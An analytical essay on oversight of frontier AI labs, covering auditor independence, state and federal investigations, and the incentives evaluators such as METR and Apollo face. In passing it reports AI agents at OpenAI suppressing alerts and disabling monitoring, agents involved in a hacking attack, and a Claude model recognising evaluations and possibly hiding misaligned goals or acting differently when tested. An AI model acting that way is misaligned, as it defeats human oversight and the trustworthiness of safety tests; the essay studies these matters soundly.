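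The Office has stronger powers under the Act. If a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether it is complying, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the developer to give them access and fine it for refusing. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Office to a systemic risk, which may lead to an evaluation. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026. They give outside experts a legal standing that no contract with a lab provides, because the lab doesn't choose the experts or control their access.

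### How much capture is there?

The fullest study of how AI companies influence American policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. The table shows the channels of influence they named most often.

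| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to prestigious companies and people | 7 |
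| Media capture | Influencing how the press covers AI | 7 |

These figures count how many experts mentioned each channel, not how much it changed policy, and only two more experts mentioned agenda-setting than advocacy. The study covers only the United States and reports what experts believed, so it can't show what the law would have looked like with less industry influence. It was also published before the AI industry's large election spending of 2026, so advocacy might rank higher in a new round of interviews.

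The results are still useful because the top channel is hard to see in public records. A lobbying register shows that a company met a minister, but not that the minister had already come to think of AI policy as a race with China or as a matter of voluntary testing. The Code's drafters met the companies openly and kept minutes, so campaigners knew about those meetings and could object to them.

Honest participation by industry is hard to distinguish from capture, since companies do know more about their models than officials do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, and that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other interests, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, who could all lose from AI and might want protection.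 This is a fair warning about a central regulator, but it doesn't answer the experts' first worry, because a company that prefers no rules has no need to seek rules against its competitors. Most of the industry lobbying against California's and New York's bills aimed to avoid rules.

Officials who hear only from companies can't tell which claims are self-serving. Independent experts give them a second opinion, which may protect against regulatory capture better than limiting meetings with companies does, as long as the experts don't depend on the same companies for their evidence.

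### Who appoints the auditor?

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on companies to find their own outside reviewers. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

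Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, so a lab with modest controls that work perfectly could pass. The accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and it leaves the companies to develop standards together. Brundage and colleagues had warned in January that labs could already influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments, and the accord does little to change that.

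On 9 September, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state certify independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Fathom, Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, so an outside group helped write the rules for its own field. The state has until January 2028 to certify the first verifiers, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

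Verifiers must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. But a press release from McNerney, the senator who wrote SB 813, describes the framework as voluntary, so a lab can choose not to use a verifier. AB 1405 doesn't obviously change that. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of an early version, describes minimum standards for audits carried out under state statutes, and California had dropped annual audits of frontier labs when SB 53 replaced SB 1047. According to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a version from March 2026 also barred auditors from having conflicts of interest or disclosing information without authorisation, and put a state agency in charge of misconduct reports. A ban on disclosure protects trade secrets, but it could also stop an auditor from warning the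 public.

| Arrangement | Must a lab use an outsider? | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Who can end the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Promised, but not enforceable | The company | Not specified | The company |
| California's SB 813 | No | The company, if it wants state-certified verification | Not specified in the official summary | The company; the state decides on certification |
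| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The company | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| AI Office evaluation under the AI Act | Yes, if the Office orders one | The AI Office | The AI Office | The AI Office |

Suppose an auditor finds that a lab's monitors miss half of the attacks staged to test them. Under the accord, the auditor reports this to the board committee, which is supposed to get the problem fixed. The public may hear nothing, and the lab can hire a different auditor the next year. A lab in California could also switch verifiers, though the state could refuse to certify a firm whose methods never found anything wrong. Only an expert appointed by the AI Office could report the finding to a regulator without fear of losing the lab as a client.

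Illinois's SB 315 also gives outside auditors a formal role. A state can do that and still let each company choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat's factories. Congress may yet override such state rules through the FRONTIER Act, or add federal audits, as Representative Trahan's November outline proposes. Whether those audits would be independent depends mostly on who appoints the auditor.

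Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" to deal with this. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron collapsed to inspect accountancy firms. American companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the board can punish a firm for bad work. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for standard contract terms, so that labs can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and says that some regulators should receive unredacted reports. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom, who would gain from more demand for audits, although the paper says that not every contributor endorses every claim.

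### Evidence that labs have to hand over

Even an auditor with good terms sees only what its contract or the law entitles it to see. Members of Congress, too, often have to rely on a lab's cooperation. Some government agencies, however, can demand documents and ask a court to enforce the demand.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. The investigation started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports from one unnamed source that the FTC requested records on security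 incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also plans to make executives testify.

The FTC's powers are broad but not quite suited to AI safety. It looks for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it can more easily investigate whether a company misled people about its safeguards than whether a model is too dangerous to build.

Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covers METR, and Curi's source expects demands to go to outside AI organisations later. METR probably knows more about the labs' internal systems than any other nonprofit, so its records could be very useful to the agency. But labs share information with METR on the understanding that it stays confidential. If they come to expect the government to obtain METR's notes, their lawyers may want METR to see less.

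California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of his office's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, as CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports. If that is accurate, subpoena power did not quickly get the state much more than OpenAI had already published. A lawsuit gives the state further means of getting documents and sworn testimony, with a judge to settle disputes.

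Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable", and that it misled the public about safety. He wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI operates and take away its profits from the practices he calls unlawful. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

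Both sides are using material that OpenAI released voluntarily. Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI cites its openness as evidence of good faith. A lab's lawyers could conclude that publishing less is safer, unless the law requires every lab to disclose.

California sued OpenAI even though it had financial reasons not to. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the American total, and half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. The suit is therefore some evidence that a government can confront an industry it depends on this heavily. But Californians elect their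 attorney general separately from the governor, who has to balance the budget and vetoed SB 1047.

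## Does cooperation with a lab weaken criticism of it?

Officials and the public know some things about AI labs only because groups such as METR and Apollo Research agreed to work with the labs. That is a good reason to cooperate, but cooperation also gives these groups access they could lose. An evaluator may therefore learn more about a lab but publish less of what it learns.

### The case for cooperating

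METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed shows what access to a lab can add. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw results for three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The results for the unreleased models rule out that explanation, and outsiders could not have got them without Anthropic's help.

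thezvi was not surprised by the finding, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same. But people have reason to doubt a company that describes its own rapid progress while preparing to sell shares, and he reports that METR's version changed many people's expectations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish used the report to argue for outside evaluators in general. "The more access reviewers have, the clearer a picture they can form," he wrote in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces.

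Evaluators who cooperate with a lab can also get it to change its work before release. For example, OpenAI changed its experiments on the gpt-oss models after reviewers including METR made recommendations. Critics who see only the finished system card can only ask for a better one next time.

Labs also tell more to people they trust. In early 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its developers' work. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in its experiments on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. METR published this and added that it now thought undetected errors in the report's other experiments were slightly more likely.

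### The case against

Critics worry first that a lab gains credibility from an evaluator's reputation. In September 2023, METR explained why it saw promise in responsible scaling policies, which tie a lab's safeguards to its models' abilities. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 and dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. METR's support had helped give such commitments credibility, but METR could not force Anthropic to keep its own.

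Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher who said evaluators have to stay on a lab's "good side", told Axios that short testing windows and limited access feel "downstream of this problem". An evaluator that has to avoid offending a lab can't insist on more testing time.

People also move from evaluators to labs, as Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang did when they joined OpenAI. Someone who hopes to make the same move has a reason to soften their criticism of a lab they might join, and readers can't tell whether they have. But Balesni later shared outside researchers' proposals with OpenAI's leaders, so people who move can bring outsiders' concerns into a lab.

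### How silence can arise without an order

An evaluator that takes no money from labs might find something damaging about the only lab it works with. Suppose it values the public benefit of publishing at 10 and each later year's engagement with the lab at 4, because that engagement would turn up other problems. If it counts each year as 0.8 of the year before, next year's engagement is worth 3.2 today and the following one 2.56. The whole series adds up to 4 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 16.

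Suppose an evaluator values publishing at 10 and its access at 16. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that publishing would end its access, its expected loss is 8, so it publishes. At 70%, the expected loss is 11.2, so it stays silent. The two options are equal at 10/16, or 62.5%.

Nobody at the lab has threatened the evaluator or even asked it to be discreet. The evaluator is acting on its own guess about how the lab's staff would react, and they might have welcomed the report. Its motive isn't selfish, since the 16 consists entirely of good it hopes to do later.

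The evaluator may be overestimating that future good, though. If it would also suppress its most damaging findings in later years, those engagements might be worth only 2 each. Future access would then be worth 8, and the evaluator should publish even if publishing is certain to end that access.

The table shows how other arrangements would change the original decision.

| Situation | Expected loss from publishing | Decision |
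|---|---|---|
| One lab, 50% chance of losing access | 0.5 × 16 = 8 | Publish |
| One lab, 70% chance | 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 | Stay silent |
| 70% chance, but a contract guarantees next year's engagement | 0.7 × 12.8 = 8.96 | Publish |
| 70% chance, but another lab would offer replacement work worth 3 a year | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | Publish |
| 50% chance, plus a 20% chance of losing each of two other labs | 8 + 2 × 0.2 × 16 = 14.4 | Stay silent |

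Guaranteeing one more year is enough to change the decision at 70%. If publishing were certain to end the relationship, the contract would have to guarantee three years, leaving only about 8.2 at risk.

Working with several labs helps if they compete for the evaluator's time, because the evaluator can then replace a lab it has offended. It makes matters worse if a report on one lab frightens the others, as in the last row. Smaller findings are also more likely to go unpublished. A finding worth 5 would stay unpublished even at a 50% risk, unless the lab was less likely to object to it.

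### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a good test of this reasoning, because METR has repeatedly criticised the company and kept working with it. METR (2025) reviewed the first of these reports, which covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in October 2025. Anthropic "largely" agreed with this review and with one by its own internal team. It said it saw many ways to improve the report and its safeguards, though it did not endorse every concern.

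METR was tougher on the report about Claude Opus 4.6. It found "significant" issues with the reasoning behind Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR was also uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Many of those tests used invented scenarios, which METR expected the model to recognise as artificial.

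METR also objected to how Anthropic had judged the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none believed better supporting software would let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and recommended proper tests instead of a small survey.

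In May METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, which concluded that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a no. METR said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

But METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions both times, partly because of public evidence. In March, METR (2026) said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, it relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research.

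The pattern continued with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. A critic could say that Anthropic gets the endorsement it wants while few people read the objections, but an honest reviewer would write the same thing if the risk really is low.

METR's access to Anthropic grew after these reviews. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's September release, and Anthropic gave METR's team employee-level access in October. METR's Ajeya Cotra still said publicly that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, as thezvi reports. This suggests Anthropic is unlikely to cut off an evaluator for criticism of this kind.

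How Anthropic would respond to harsher criticism is still unknown. In its March review, METR could rate a problem "critical" if it was severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion, but METR did not use that rating. Anthropic might also be less patient with evaluators who have less of a reputation.

### Apollo's refusal

Apollo Research protected its reputation by declining to give a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Apollo received one early version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

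Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop, and declined to make a formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in a joint statement that Apollo's testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

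The UK's AI Security Institute had the same difficulty but published its results. It tested an early version of the model for three working days and found no sabotage of safety research. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when the institute showed it pairs of conversations, the model picked out the evaluation 80% of the time. The institute warned that the model might act differently given a real opportunity for sabotage. Readers learn more from this than from a refusal, but they may forget the warning and remember only that the institute found no sabotage.

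*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on LessWrong, complains that Anthropic buried Apollo's refusal "as a procedural footnote" instead of treating it as an alarm. The critique is right that the refusal did not stop the release. But Anthropic gave the refusal its own section and printed Apollo's reasons, so it did not claim Apollo's approval.

It is unclear whether Apollo Research lost access to Anthropic's models because of the refusal. Apollo lists assessments of OpenAI and Meta models from the following months, up to July 2026, but none of a later Anthropic model. However, the list also omits Claude Opus 4.5, which came out before the refusal, so Apollo was not assessing every Anthropic model even then. Anthropic said at the time of the refusal that it still wanted to work with Apollo.

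### Findings that arrive late or incomplete

Labs have sometimes had the power to withhold an evaluator's findings. METR could not publish what it learned in its early pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic. METR disclosed that Anthropic still had a general right to veto publication of the March 2026 review. Anthropic did not use it, and required only that METR reword one minor point about how the model's training differed from its predecessor's. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

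METR dropped or softened some of its criticisms because of things Anthropic told it privately. For example, it wanted an explanation for why Opus 4.6 refused safety research less often than earlier models, and withdrew the complaint after Anthropic gave one. The explanation may have been good, but readers can't check it. METR did mark each point it settled this way.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones in an updated review but kept its complaint about the survey. METR published both reviews and recommended the original, so readers can see what Anthropic's first version lacked. Publishing only the updated review would have made the lab's work look better than it was.

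The November report shows how much a lab can still remove. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and METR's team disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal, according to a German repost of its summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

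All of these restrictions came from contracts or from Anthropic's decisions, and METR disclosed them. Self-censorship is harder to document because evaluators don't mark what they choose to leave out. The clearest admission came from the Hugging Face investigators, who said that worry about future invitations had affected their judgment while drafting and redacting.

### Critics who reject the shared agenda

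People who want AI development stopped would object even if evaluators published everything. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on the systems that evaluators are helping labs to release, so a more careful risk report would not meet its demand. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi traces the underlying disagreement to whether Anthropic's methods can handle the dangers. Anthropic looks good to someone who thinks they can, even with difficulty. If the problems go well beyond those methods, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone." An evaluator who helps Anthropic improve its tests is doing useful work on the first view, but on the second the improved tests may give people false confidence.

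But people who want a halt also need evidence to persuade others. METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is among the best evidence they have, and METR got it by cooperating with Anthropic.

Critics in AI ethics object to the problems that safety groups choose to work on. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how the AI safety community decides what counts as knowledge. It traces the origins of three ideas that united the community: AI safety itself, existential risk (the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), and effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good). It also describes how the community develops and spreads these ideas through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions.

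Forecasts, careers, papers and competitions in AI safety can strengthen one another. A forecast that powerful AI is close makes a career in safety look urgent, and people who choose that career then write papers and enter competitions based on the same forecast. The description of the podcast interview *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* calls this a "spiral of reproduced urgency". It also links much of the field to American fear that China will build AGI first.

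Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on the study to criticise the view that catastrophe is inherent in AI, separate from how people use it. It traces this view to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that highly capable machines might come to dominate people.

If Ahmed and colleagues are right, cooperation could weaken criticism even if no evaluator feared losing access. Evaluators and lab staff who learned about AI from the same forums may agree too easily about what needs testing. METR's March review had this kind of narrow scope. Anthropic's report covered eight ways the model might commit sabotage, and METR noted that the report did not aim to cover other harms. METR's agreement that the risk was "very low" therefore does not apply to discrimination, jobs or privacy, though a reader who sees only the headline might think it does.

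But a study of how a community came to share its beliefs can't show that the beliefs are wrong. METR's November report also fits poorly with the idea of a self-reinforcing spiral, because its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the data made insiders more worried than their shared outlook had. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, well below the twofold increase METR estimated.

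Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers defining AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but argues that this conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field. The definition would put work on biased hiring software in the same field as work on sabotage, but it would not settle which should get more money or more of a lab's limited time for outsiders.

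### Can cooperative and hostile groups divide the work?

If evaluators can't risk criticizing a lab bluntly, groups with no access to lose might do it instead. In late 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic, including its spending on computing power, its weakened safety policy and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Dario Amodei answered at length with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its delay of a Mythos model. Calvin did not need access to Anthropic's models to make these complaints. But he could not have learned from outside about the methodological problems in Anthropic's side-task experiments, which the company disclosed privately to METR.

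The two kinds of work sometimes complement each other. METR's Frontier Risk Report gave Secure AI Now evidence that it could not have collected itself but could present to Congress, and METR did not have to campaign for a law.

This works only if the evaluator publishes. Hostile groups can make up for an evaluator's mild tone, but when the evaluator in the example above stays silent, no campaigner can raise the finding because none of them knows about it.

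The groups can also damage each other. A lab can answer a protester by pointing out that METR agrees the risk is very low, without mentioning METR's objections to the lab's argument. Campaigners who call METR a captive of Anthropic may make METR's next critical report easier to dismiss. Experiments on other movements suggest that militants can make moderates slightly more popular, but the experiments didn't test whether moderates then publish more or get better terms.

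Outside pressure could help evaluators most by winning them better terms, since a guarantee of future access makes it safer to publish. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's work in October 2026, a month after more than 200 researchers had signed a letter setting out conditions for embedded evaluation. The letter may have helped, but evaluators wrote it themselves, so it is not an example of hostile groups winning concessions for cooperative ones. It also did little for critics in AI ethics, who want outsiders to examine harms that a longer contract to study sabotage would not cover.
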